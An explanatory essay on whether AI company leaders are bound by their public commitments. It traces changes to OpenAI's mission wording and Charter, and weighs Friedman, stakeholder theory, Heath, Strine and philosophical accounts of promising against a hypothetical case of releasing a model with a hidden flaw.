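# Whether AI company leaders must honour their public commitments, and what holds a company to its stated mission

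## What AI companies have promised, and in what form

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly stated what they exist to do and how they will behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory meant to benefit humanity as a whole. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, presents itself as devoted to developing AI responsibly. Google and others have published principles and safety policies. Companies have since reworded some of these statements, withdrawn others and failed to meet a few, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some think a published commitment is a promise that the company must keep. Others think it describes the company's present intentions, which it may revise as it learns. Still others think such statements count for little unless a court or regulator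 can enforce them.

A public commitment is a published statement by a company or its leader about what the company will or will not do, on which others may rely. Both a sentence on a website and a clause in an agreement with a state official qualify, but a company may face only some embarrassment for breaking the first and court action for breaking the second.

### Five kinds of statement

A mission statement is a company's short account of why it exists. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do) "benefits all of humanity". This addresses everyone and rules out almost nothing, since it would be hard to name a product launch or an investment that plainly breaks it. It can still carry some legal weight. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, an organisation that has no owners and whose directors may not take a share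 of what it earns. Most American charities file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, on which they are asked to state their mission. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, points out that the IRS can use the answer to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

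Published principles are longer and set out how a company means to pursue its mission. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". This is more definite than the mission because it identifies a danger, but nobody could measure how much resistance is enough. The audience is again the public, along with staff and possible recruits. The company can write and edit its principles without anyone else's agreement, so any legal force they have must come from elsewhere, such as the law against misleading customers or investors.

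An outsider can check whether a company has kept a specific policy pledge. StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026* (2026) reported Altman's announcement in September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access to its systems, as Anthropic had said it would. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and described rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Outsiders can check whether the assessors arrived, but it is harder to judge whether they saw enough. Safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also consist largely of specific pledges, and their close readers are mostly researchers, regulators and rival companies.

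Pledges made to governments have a named recipient but otherwise vary widely. Those that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 were voluntary. In October 2025, however, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who in return did not object to its corporate restructuring. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, whose job includes policing charities. In Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is there to benefit. For OpenAI, according to the state's own Delaware News (2025), those people are "all of humanity". The California memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint one more director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published a year after the deal, concedes that OpenAI met this duty about six weeks early by appointing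 Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Because the duty specified a number and a date, the review has little to criticise except that OpenAI met the minimum and not the intent.

The last form is a purpose written into a certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a corporation and fixes its purpose and share rights. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Willison (2026) quotes its 2021 certificate, which gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions have "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) lists the balancing requirement among the things investors should know before Anthropic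 sells shares to the public. Although the wording is as vague as any mission statement, a PBC's directors must weigh the stated benefit as part of their fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. A certificate is also harder to change than a web page. When OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a PBC, it said that its nonprofit would hold consent rights over changes to the mission, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*.

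The more precise statements are often the less binding ones. OpenAI's pledge on outside assessors is specific, but the company could drop it tomorrow by its own decision. Anthropic's purpose clause is legally binding, though it is loose enough to cover nearly anything the company might want to do.

### OpenAI's founding announcement and its Charter

OpenAI has issued statements of all these kinds, and over a longer period than its rivals. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, introduced it in a post on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Its stated goal was to develop AI for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Most of the rest of the post is worded less firmly. The founders *hope* to grow an institution that can put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest, they *expect* to work with companies, and they will *encourage* researchers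 to publish. But they say without qualification that OpenAI will share any patents it has with the world.

In OpenAI's founding post, as it appears on the company's site today, the founders say that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the post on the day it came out, with the sentence ending "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quotes OpenAI's website with the same ending. The original therefore almost certainly included "safely", though the current page still bears the 2015 date and has no notice of an edit. Nothing shows who removed the word, when, or whether the change was deliberate, and a slip in moving the page from one system to another could have had the same result. The change still matters, because it removes safety as a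 limit on how widely OpenAI should spread the technology and leaves only feasibility.

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. Despite its name, the Charter is a statement of principles, not a legal founding document. It opens with the mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI then lists its commitments under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. It commits to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says that it publishes most of its research for now, but expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

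Two passages in the Charter have drawn most of the later argument. The first is the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Lawyers use "fiduciary duty" for a duty that somebody can enforce, and a web page cannot create one just by using the term. In 2018, however, a nonprofit governed OpenAI, and Delaware's attorney general could act for that nonprofit's beneficiaries. The sentence was therefore close to a layman's description of the legal position, and it was reasonable to read it as more than rhetoric.

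OpenAI also commits in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any rival that gets near AGI first, provided the rival has the right values and takes safety seriously. It worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

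This is a remarkable commitment for a company to publish, since ordinary firms do not offer to stop competing when a rival pulls ahead. But it leaves OpenAI many ways out. OpenAI judges whether the rival's values are the right ones and whether its precautions are serious. It also estimates the odds, and the stated threshold is only "typical". The rival then has to agree to terms. The clause also does not apply while OpenAI is ahead, which is where the company aims to be, according to the Charter's section on technical leadership. Someone could argue that OpenAI has never broken the clause and also that the clause was never likely to constrain it. Still, the clause does not seem empty, because a reader of the Charter could fairly complain if a rival met the description and OpenAI kept competing without explanation.

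### The mission in the tax returns

OpenAI also states its mission in its yearly returns to the IRS. These are a more exact record than its website because each return is dated and stays as filed. Willison extracted the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

| Return for | What OpenAI gave as its mission | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build "safe AI technology"; share plans openly | First wording |
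| 2018–2019 | The same, without the passage on openness | Sharing of plans and capabilities goes |
| 2020 | Benefit "humanity" | "As a whole" goes |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI will now build the safe technology itself |
| 2022–2023 | Build AI "that safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" comes in |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Everything else goes, including "safe", "safely" and the words on financial return |

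Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the last of these changes while reading the 2024 return, which OpenAI filed in late 2025. In an article Mint published in February 2026, he argued that the removal of "safely" and of the words about financial return signals that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He tied the change to the restructuring the company completed in autumn 2025.

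Press accounts then oversimplified the story. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, published in Fortune, Gioino (2026) wrote that every earlier filing had contained "safely". Her own list of the wordings contradicts this, since the filings up to 2021 have "safe AI technology" and only those for 2022 and 2023 have "safely". The list also has six wordings, which makes five changes, not six. The mission sentence in the 2018 Charter also lacked "safely", which further weakens the idea of a sudden turn. OpenAI had been giving the public one mission and the IRS another for about six years, and in the 2024 return it brought the IRS version into line with the public one.

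Gioino printed a reply from OpenAI saying, in effect, that its goal had not changed. The passage comes from a post about the company's structure dated 27 December 2024, more than a year before Ebrahim's article, so OpenAI was not answering him. OpenAI (2024) writes that it rephrased its mission to the present sentence in 2019 (the Charter suggests 2018), and that it planned to achieve this mission mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" and sharing the benefits widely. It adds: "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity."

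This answer is a reasonable defence on safety. OpenAI did not abandon the word in 2025, and it had used the shorter sentence all along while continuing to write about safety next to it. But the answer states the goal so generally that hardly any rewording could count as a change. It also does not defend deleting the phrase about financial return. That phrase told donors and recruits that no investor was waiting for a return, which "benefiting humanity" does not. OpenAI took on investors in 2019 and kept the phrase in its tax returns for that year and the next four. This deletion is arguably the more important of the two, and it has had less attention.

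Ebrahim also worries that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. Under the memorandum with California, the certificate of OpenAI's new for-profit company must require its board to consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general, one of the two officials best placed to enforce the mission, described it as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology" when she announced her own review. That offers some protection, but it depends on her reading of a mission that no longer mentions safety.

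### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of five principles under Altman's name. "Democratization" means resisting the concentration of power and leaving key decisions about AI to democratic processes, not just AI laboratories. "Empowerment" means giving users wide latitude, with caution where the harms are uncertain. Altman calls for huge amounts of AI infrastructure under "universal prosperity", and for work with governments and other companies against new risks such as engineered pathogens under "resilience". "Adaptability" means that OpenAI will update its positions as it learns. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interpreted the list as also justifying OpenAI's business decisions. Altman partly agrees, writing that the company's enormous purchases of computing power, which "look weird" beside its revenue,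 follow from its belief in universal prosperity.

The new text omits the clause on assisting a rival, the fiduciary duty to humanity and the definition of AGI. Its closest equivalent to the old clause is a forecast that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In the Charter, OpenAI uses "commit" or "committed" five times, each time for a different and fairly definite undertaking. In the new text, Altman uses either word only once, in the last sentence, about "doing our part to make the future better than the past".

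Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, a natural inference, but OpenAI had not said so. The Charter, including the clause, was still on its website on 16 August 2026, nearly four months after the new principles appeared, and Altman's post does not mention it. In June OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's, while the Charter still describes "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", so OpenAI presents both sets as current. In 2025 a campaign against the company's restructuring plan had already listed the clause among the safeguards at stake, and Not For Private Gain's *Follow up* marked its future as "unknown". Under "adaptability" Altman promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he could have begun by stating whether the old clause still held.

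Other remarks by the company's leaders make the Charter harder to read as a current commitment. In September 2026, Brockman welcomed "the AGI era" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which draws on Axios. If so, the mission's central term no longer has the fairly testable meaning that the Charter gives it. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* relays a report that Altman told staff OpenAI cannot afford to lose ground to competitors. That account is second-hand, and the remark does not strictly contradict a clause about one special kind of competitor, but it does not suggest a company ready to stand down. In late November, Altman and Brockman published another statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.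 Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future, and that they want other developers to commit to the same. "Would rather" expresses a preference, though they seem to intend it as a pledge.

Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job in 2019 and joined OpenAI because of the Charter's clause about assisting a safer rival. She knew the Charter was not a contract and that the clause left much to OpenAI's judgement. She may still have been entitled to expect the company to stop competing and help the rival if the clause's conditions were met, or at least to tell her before it gave up that commitment. Someone who reads the Charter as a description of what OpenAI's leaders thought in 2018 will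 say she was entitled to neither. What could she, or any other reader, fairly expect?

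## Whether leaders owe the public more than obedience to the law

A researcher who joined OpenAI because of its Charter can cite it as a reason the company owes them something. But most of the people a powerful AI system might harm have never read or relied on a company's charter. Do an AI company's leaders owe these people anything beyond obeying the law, apart from any duties that promises create?

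In *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, Luigi Zingales traces the debate over what business leaders owe the public back at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the Harvard Law Review. On one view, executives owe loyalty to a company's owners and only lawful, honest dealing to everyone else. On the opposing view, a company's effects on people give its leaders duties to them, whatever the law says.

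Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and its engineers find in private tests that a skilled user could get it to help make a biological weapon. They estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage. Fixing the flaw would take six months and cost the company $1 billion in profit. No law forbids the release or requires the company to report the result, and nobody outside the company could find the flaw. May the chief executive release the model now?

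### Loyalty to owners

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) gave the best-known defence of loyalty to owners in *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for the New York Times. An executive, he writes, is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish. They usually want the highest profit they can get within "the basic rules of the society", which include both law and "ethical custom". The executive may also feel duties to his church, his city or his conscience. He can meet these by giving away his own salary or leaving his job, but not by giving away the owners' money.

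Much of the essay is about democracy. If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, Friedman says, the executive has in effect taxed the shareholders, customers or workers and decided alone how to spend the money. He argues that taxing and spending are jobs for elected governments, which courts and legislatures can check, and nobody elected the executive. In his view, people who want less pollution should persuade their fellow citizens to pass a law, and if they fail, they should not get their way through "undemocratic procedures". Friedman also doubts that the executive would do much good. An executive asked to help fight inflation, for instance, knows how to run his company, but that does not make him an expert on inflation.

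Friedman's view is stricter on business than its reputation suggests. Elrick and Thies point out that the famous wording, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, appears only once in his writings, as the headline of this essay. The full sentence, which he took from his 1962 book, limits business to "open and free competition without deception or fraud".

Friedman would therefore forbid the company in the example from telling anyone that its model was safe. If the company simply says nothing, whether he would object depends on ethical custom, which he never defines. Most people would condemn a seller who knowingly and silently exposed strangers to deadly danger. But pollution harms strangers too, and Friedman treats voluntary spending on reducing it as a misuse of other people's money. Perhaps he would reply that custom tolerates ordinary pollution but not secret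 mortal danger. That seems the most sensible reading of him, but a stricter follower could say that no law forbids the release, so it may go ahead. The executive could still resign, but that would not protect the people at risk.

The democratic argument is also less persuasive here than it is for pollution, because citizens can see smoke and vote to limit it but cannot vote on a flaw they have never heard of. An executive who releases the model without disclosing the flaw has decided a public question by himself, as much as one who spends company money on a favourite cause. The doubt about expertise hardly applies either, since the company's engineers know more about this danger than any official does. This suggests that the executive should tell the government what he has found and give it time to respond, not that he should decide how much risk society will bear. Someone who shares Friedman's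 concern for democracy could accept such a duty, although it too would cost the owners money that no law requires them to spend.

### Owners who want more than profit

Friedman generally assumes that owners want money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales agree with him that executives should serve shareholders, but think that many shareholders want other things too. Some pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car, and they presumably don't want their company to ignore harms that they try to avoid in their own lives. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales later described a sharp rise in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes at the expense of market value.

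Friedman's followers would say that companies should make the money and let shareholders give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where a shareholder's dollar does as much good as the company's. They reject it when the activity that makes the profit also causes the harm, and the harm is hard to undo. Their example is a chain of shops that sells the high-capacity gun magazines used in mass killings. Spending the profits on gun control might well do less good than never selling the magazines. A dangerous AI model is probably such a case, especially if anyone can download it and keep a copy.

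They make the point precisely with a small model. A company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or earn $100 and cause none. Society as a whole does better from the clean choice, by $100 to $90. Each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to harm suffered by others. A shareholder with a λ of 0 ignores it, and one with a λ of 1 counts a dollar of harm to strangers as heavily as a dollar of profit. When her vote would decide the matter, she chooses the clean option if her λ is greater than the profit lost divided by the harm avoided:

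λ > (150 − 100) / 60 = 5/6

Only a very public-spirited shareholder would vote for the clean option at these prices. In the AI example, though, the company would give up $1 billion to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in harm. That is an expected harm of $10 billion, so any shareholder with a λ above one tenth would vote to delay. If the possible disaster is big enough, even mildly public-spirited shareholders will want caution, and an executive who serves them will have to be cautious too.

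The shareholders in the example don't know about the flaw, so they cannot vote on it. Hart and Zingales also describe "amoral drift", in which public companies abandon their scruples even when most shareholders share them. Suppose a company is worth $100 if run the clean way and $150 if run the dirty way. A bidder who cares only about money plans to run it the dirty way, offers $120, and threatens to buy out holdouts at a lower price. Each small shareholder sells because she thinks her own decision won't change the outcome, even though she might have voted against the change. Nobody makes the opposite bid, because someone who paid $150 for the dirty company and cleaned it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales concede that American law now makes bids like the first difficult, but they think some drift continues because many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise share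 value. Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy.

But even if shareholders knew everything and voted on everything, they would protect the public only as far as their consciences led them to. A farmer in Kenya who owns no shares could complain that the owners were callous but not, on this view, that the executive had failed in any duty to her.

### Duties to the people a company affects

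Stakeholder theory gives the farmer a place in the company's decisions. R. Edward Freeman, who developed the idea in the late 1970s while helping to train executives at AT&T, defined a stakeholder in *Strategic Management* (1984) as any person or group that can help or hinder a corporation in achieving its purpose, or that is affected when it does. He wrote the book largely to help managers understand the world around their firms, and a manager can recognise that a group is affected without owing it anything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stakeholder*, the ethical version of the theory also requires managers to pursue their stakeholders' interests jointly or to balance them.

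So the chief executive must take account of the people his model might kill, but it is unclear how much weight he must give them. His customers want the model now, his employees want their shares to rise, and some patients may benefit from research done with it. An executive who wanted to release the model could say that he had weighed all these interests and found that they favoured release, and it would be hard to prove him wrong.

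The stakeholders with the most influence may also want much the same as the shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies Hart and Zingales' idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It identifies "superstakeholders", such as scarce technical staff and big technology suppliers, who have large stakes in an AI company's future profits. After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated. Shifting power from shareholders to stakeholders does little for the farmer if the stakeholders who gain it are Microsoft and engineers with equity.

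The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), offers a narrower rule that gives clearer answers. He justifies letting firms seek profit on the grounds that, under ideal conditions, competition leads to Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Those conditions include buyers who know what they are buying and firms that pay for all the costs they cause. When a condition is not met, which economists call a market failure, a firm may be able to make money by leaving other people worse off. Heath concludes that managers may pursue profit, but not by exploiting market failures, even where the law allows it. In a review of the book, Rauterberg (2016) notes that Heath endorses much of the shareholder view while criticising how people apply it.

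This rule forbids the release in the example. The extra $1 billion depends on the public not knowing about the flaw, and on the company not having to pay for a $10 trillion disaster, which it could never afford. Heath also has a good answer to the charge of private taxation. An executive who delays the release is refusing a gain that the reasons for letting firms seek profit don't cover, rather than spending the owners' money on a cause of his own.

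Critics doubt that the rule works in real markets. This is the main objection in Steinberg's *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (2017). Real markets have many failures at once, and economists have long known that correcting one while the others remain can make things worse. If a careful company holds back and a careless rival takes its customers, the public may be no safer. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) adds that Heath's approach would permit significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market. For example, a model could put thousands of translators out of work by doing their job more cheaply, without exploiting any market failure, and the rule would not protect them.

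These objections show that Heath's account of what companies owe people is incomplete. They are less troubling in the case of the hidden flaw, since it is hard to see how hiding a deadly defect could make a market work better. The point about rivals is more serious, and Hart and Zingales leave open whether a company may do harm that others would do anyway.

Another argument for a duty to the farmer doesn't depend on any theory of markets. Nobody may put another person's life at serious risk without that person's agreement. Customers could perhaps accept the danger for themselves if the company told them about it, but the farmer has never used the model and hasn't agreed to any risk from it.

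Everyone imposes some risk on others without asking. A driver might kill a pedestrian on any trip, and if every such risk wronged somebody, we could hardly leave the house. But drivers expose one another to similar dangers, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and public rules limit how fast people may drive. In the AI example, the danger runs one way, the company collects much of the gain, and no public rule covers the flaw. The farmer might also gain if the model sped up work on a malaria vaccine, and that should count in favour of releasing it at some point, but it is much harder to see how that benefit could justify keeping the flaw secret from her.

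Her position also weakens Friedman's argument from democracy. Even if the United States Congress had learned of the danger and chosen to allow it, she would have had no vote in electing that Congress. Friedman applies the American revolutionaries' complaint about "taxation without representation" to shareholders, but it fits her situation better, since shareholders can at least sell their shares.

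### What leaders know, and what they have said

If executives' duties covered only the dangers they knew about, they could escape those duties by not running tests. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, tries to prevent this in *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (2025), which calls ignorance "a foundational breach of the duty to avoid harming others". He argues that before a company sells an AI tool, its executives and directors should find out whether the tool could help someone make a lethal weapon or deepen a suicidal user's despair. If a developer pleads that it could not understand or control its own creation, Strine would treat that as an admission of liability.

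In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) insists that the law say company leaders "shall" consider workers, consumers, communities, the environment and society as well as shareholders. He also argues that companies should at first have to pay for harm their AI causes, whether or not they were at fault. Courts could later allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. Strine thinks boards should create committees that understand how the company makes money from AI, and should encourage employees to speak up.

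Strine and Friedman agree that society should set the limits on business through law. But Friedman does not object in his essay to companies lobbying to loosen those limits, and Strine thinks such lobbying is much of the problem. He describes technology companies that profess ethical commitments while working to undermine regulation. He also points to tobacco, asbestos and opioids, where shareholders kept profits from products whose makers never fully paid for the damage. If companies help to write the rules, obeying them is not much of a concession. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for Friedman, because he relies on politics to restrain companies.

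Strine is less convincing about how much risk is acceptable. He says that companies should take only the risk that a safe product might not sell, and never risk the well-being of society. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any powerful model, as well as most new drugs. He also thinks that AI's benefits are so far "more illusory than concrete", which an executive who expects AI to cure diseases will not accept. This disagreement makes no difference in the example, because a six-month delay does little harm compared with the danger, but it would matter a great deal if the flaw took ten years to fix.

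Some AI leaders have publicly warned of a disaster much larger than the one in the example. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Do these leaders have a heavier duty than a rival who dismisses the risk?

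A simple argument that leaders owe the public more than obedience to the law is that we generally blame people more for harm they foresaw. A landlord who has warned his tenants that the wiring might start a fire cannot later claim he didn't foresee one. But the signatories warned about AI in general, not about a particular model, and some of them may believe that AI will be safer if they help to build it. Also, if warning the public added to a leader's duties, leaders would have a reason to keep quiet, and those who took the danger least seriously would have the fewest duties.

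Strine's duty to find out helps with this last problem. A sceptical rival with the same evidence has the same duty to test its model and to hold it back if the tests go badly. So the warning probably doesn't change what the signatories must do, but having signed it, they can hardly claim that catastrophe was too far-fetched to prepare for. If they released the flawed model, they would deserve more blame than someone who had looked carefully and honestly judged it harmless. They also owe the public an explanation of why they are building something they have described as a possible cause of extinction.

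### What Friedman's view implies for a company with a mission

Someone who rejects all these further duties and accepts Friedman's view instead should still expect more from a company that advertises a mission than from one that doesn't.

Friedman allows that owners may want something other than profit. If people set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, he says, its manager should aim to provide that service. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, so by Friedman's reasoning its managers had to serve that purpose. A public benefit corporation is a mixed case. Its investors know when they buy shares that the directors must consider more than profit, but The Fletcher School notes that the board decides how to weigh the different interests.

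The complaint about taxing shareholders is also weaker if the company commits to its mission before investors buy in. In Hart and Zingales' example, a founder who commits her company to the clean option before selling it receives $100 instead of $150. The buyers get a company worth what they paid, and the founder bears the $50 loss herself, which Friedman does not object to. Investors who bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic when the mission was already public are in a similar position to those buyers. If they paid more because they expected the company to put profit ahead of its mission, they took a risk, and an executive who keeps to the mission is not taking money that belongs to them.

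Friedman calls it "hypocritical window dressing" when companies do something profitable and describe it as social responsibility. He cannot summon much indignation about it, though he admires owners who disdain such tactics as "approaching fraud". But a mission can do more than improve a company's image. Donors may give money because of it, and researchers may turn down better-paid jobs. If a company's leaders never meant to follow the mission, they got that money and work by deception, which Friedman's own rule forbids.

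The rule does not cover leaders who believed in the mission when they published it and later changed their minds. If OpenAI's leaders meant what they wrote in 2018 about assisting a safer rival, they did not deceive the researcher who joined the next year. She would have to argue that they still had a duty to do what they wrote.

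## The case that a public commitment binds as a promise does

The researcher's simplest argument is that the clause was a promise. Most people think a promise still binds someone who made it sincerely but later changed his mind. But she would have to show that OpenAI promised to help a safer rival and didn't just describe its plans. She would also have to explain how OpenAI could have promised her anything in 2018, before it knew of her.

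### Promises, intentions, predictions and hopes

People can talk about their future conduct in several ways, and what they owe their listeners depends on which they choose. In *A simple theory of promising* (2006), the philosopher David Owens imagines an organiser who has hired a coach to take people to an anti-war march and asks a friend whether to keep him a seat. The friend hasn't decided, but he predicts that he will go. He now owes it to her not to mislead her, to have reasonable grounds for his prediction, and to warn her if he finds out that he won't be there, so that she can give someone else the seat. But if the next morning's newspaper convinces him that the war is just, he may stay at home.

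His duties would be the same if he had decided to go and simply told her so. If he promises to go, however, a warning is no longer enough, and he must turn up unless she releases him. This difference does not depend on how sure she can be that he will go. Owens also describes a man who assures a friend that he will miss a party because his doctor expects a vaccine to keep him in bed. The friend can rely on this more safely than on most people's intentions, but if the doctor is wrong, the man is free to go to the party.

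According to Owens, a speaker makes a promise only if he means to take on an obligation and lets the other person know it. Saying "I will take you home" can be enough in the right situation, even without the words "I promise". A speaker can also tell someone that he has decided to go and that she should plan on it, but that he isn't promising. Someone who states an aspiration, such as a hope of making AI safe, owes less still. He should mean it and presumably make some effort, but nobody can complain merely because he failed.

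AI companies' public statements range from hopes, such as those in OpenAI's founding post, to commitments, such as those in its Charter. Plain statements about the future are harder to classify. A company that writes "We will publish a safety report with every new model" could mean to bind itself or only to describe its present policy.

Owens borrows a similar case from the legal scholar Charles Fried. You sell a house, keep the empty lot next door, and tell the buyer you intend to build your own home on it. Several years later you sell the lot to someone who builds a petrol station. Owens thinks you have not necessarily wronged the buyer if you were sincere and reasonable and made no promise. The buyer may reply that a seller who says such a thing knows how a buyer will take it.

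Another legal scholar, Patrick Atiyah, would side with the buyer if your behaviour reasonably indicated that you meant to bind yourself, whatever you actually intended. Owens replies with the case of a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that his former girlfriend is standing in for the bride. He surely isn't obliged to give up the woman he meant to marry. But he made an innocent mistake in a confusing situation. A company that publishes a policy while it is recruiting staff and raising money has time to choose its words, and usually lawyers to check them. If it wants to state only a present intention, it can say so. If it writes "commit" without that qualification, readers are entitled to treat the statement as a commitment.

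### Three accounts of why promises bind

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume found it mysterious that anyone could create a duty just by speaking. A mere resolution binds nobody, and he thought people could no more change what is right or wrong by willing it than they could change the motions of the heavens. He concluded that promising is a human invention. Suppose your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow, but neither of us trusts the other, so we work alone and both lose our harvests. People solved this problem by agreeing on a form of words. Anyone who uses it and then breaks their word faces "the penalty of never being trusted again". Self-interest is the first reason to keep a promise, and a moral feeling develops later because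 everyone benefits from the practice.

Hume allows few excuses for breaking a promise. He thinks a promise binds even a speaker who secretly didn't mean it, unless he was obviously joking, so a company that wrote "commit" could not escape by explaining that it had privately meant "intend". A promise made under pressure can also bind. A badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon must pay, while a man who promises money to a robber need not, though both spoke out of fear. Hume thinks we treat them differently because this suits society. By that standard, a company that made a safety pledge to avoid stricter regulation is more like the surgeon's patient, since the public gains if such pledges hold.

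Hume's penalty for breaking a promise, the loss of trust, may not worry an AI company much, because a customer who no longer believes anything OpenAI publishes may still find ChatGPT useful. Hume could say that breaking the commitment would be wrong anyway, but T. M. Scanlon thinks that accounts based on a convention misidentify who is wronged. If breaking a promise is wrong because it damages a useful practice, it harms everybody who relies on that practice. Scanlon objected that the main victim seems to be the person who received the promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains.

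In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon starts instead from the duty not to mislead people. Under his Principle M, which Lee (2010) reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*, it is wrong to get someone to do something by making her expect a return that you don't intend to give, when you can foresee that she will suffer a significant loss. Another principle requires care not to raise false expectations that would cost people dearly. Someone who has raised one can often put things right by giving a warning or paying for the loss, as Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out. Scanlon's Principle F, which covers promises, is stricter. It has six conditions:

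1. A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, unless B agrees that A need not.
2. A knows that B wants assurance of this.
3. A acts in order to give B that assurance, and has good reason to believe that he has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

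A must then do what he said, unless B lets him off or he has some "special justification". This holds even if B has lost nothing and never acted on the assurance. Scanlon gives the example of a man with an embarrassing secret who asks you to promise not to tell it. He would have acted the same way if you had refused, but once you have promised, you owe it to him to keep the secret.

Critics say this reasoning is circular. You must mow my lawn because I expect you to, but I expect you to because you promised and therefore must. Scanlon answers, in Owens' account, that a speaker who states a firm intention under these conditions is already bound, and that by adding "trust me" he acknowledges the duty and strengthens it. It is also unclear what Scanlon should say about a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. The duty cannot depend entirely on expectations,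 because a company could then escape having to keep future promises by breaking enough earlier ones.

Joseph Raz explains the duty without appealing to expectations. He argues that people have a "normative power", an ability to change their own duties by acts that they intend to have that effect, and that they have it because it is valuable for them to have it. A promise also gives the speaker a reason to set aside some competing considerations. If I promise to water your plants tomorrow, for instance, I shouldn't stay at home because my own plants need me more. The example comes from Molina (2019), in *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?*

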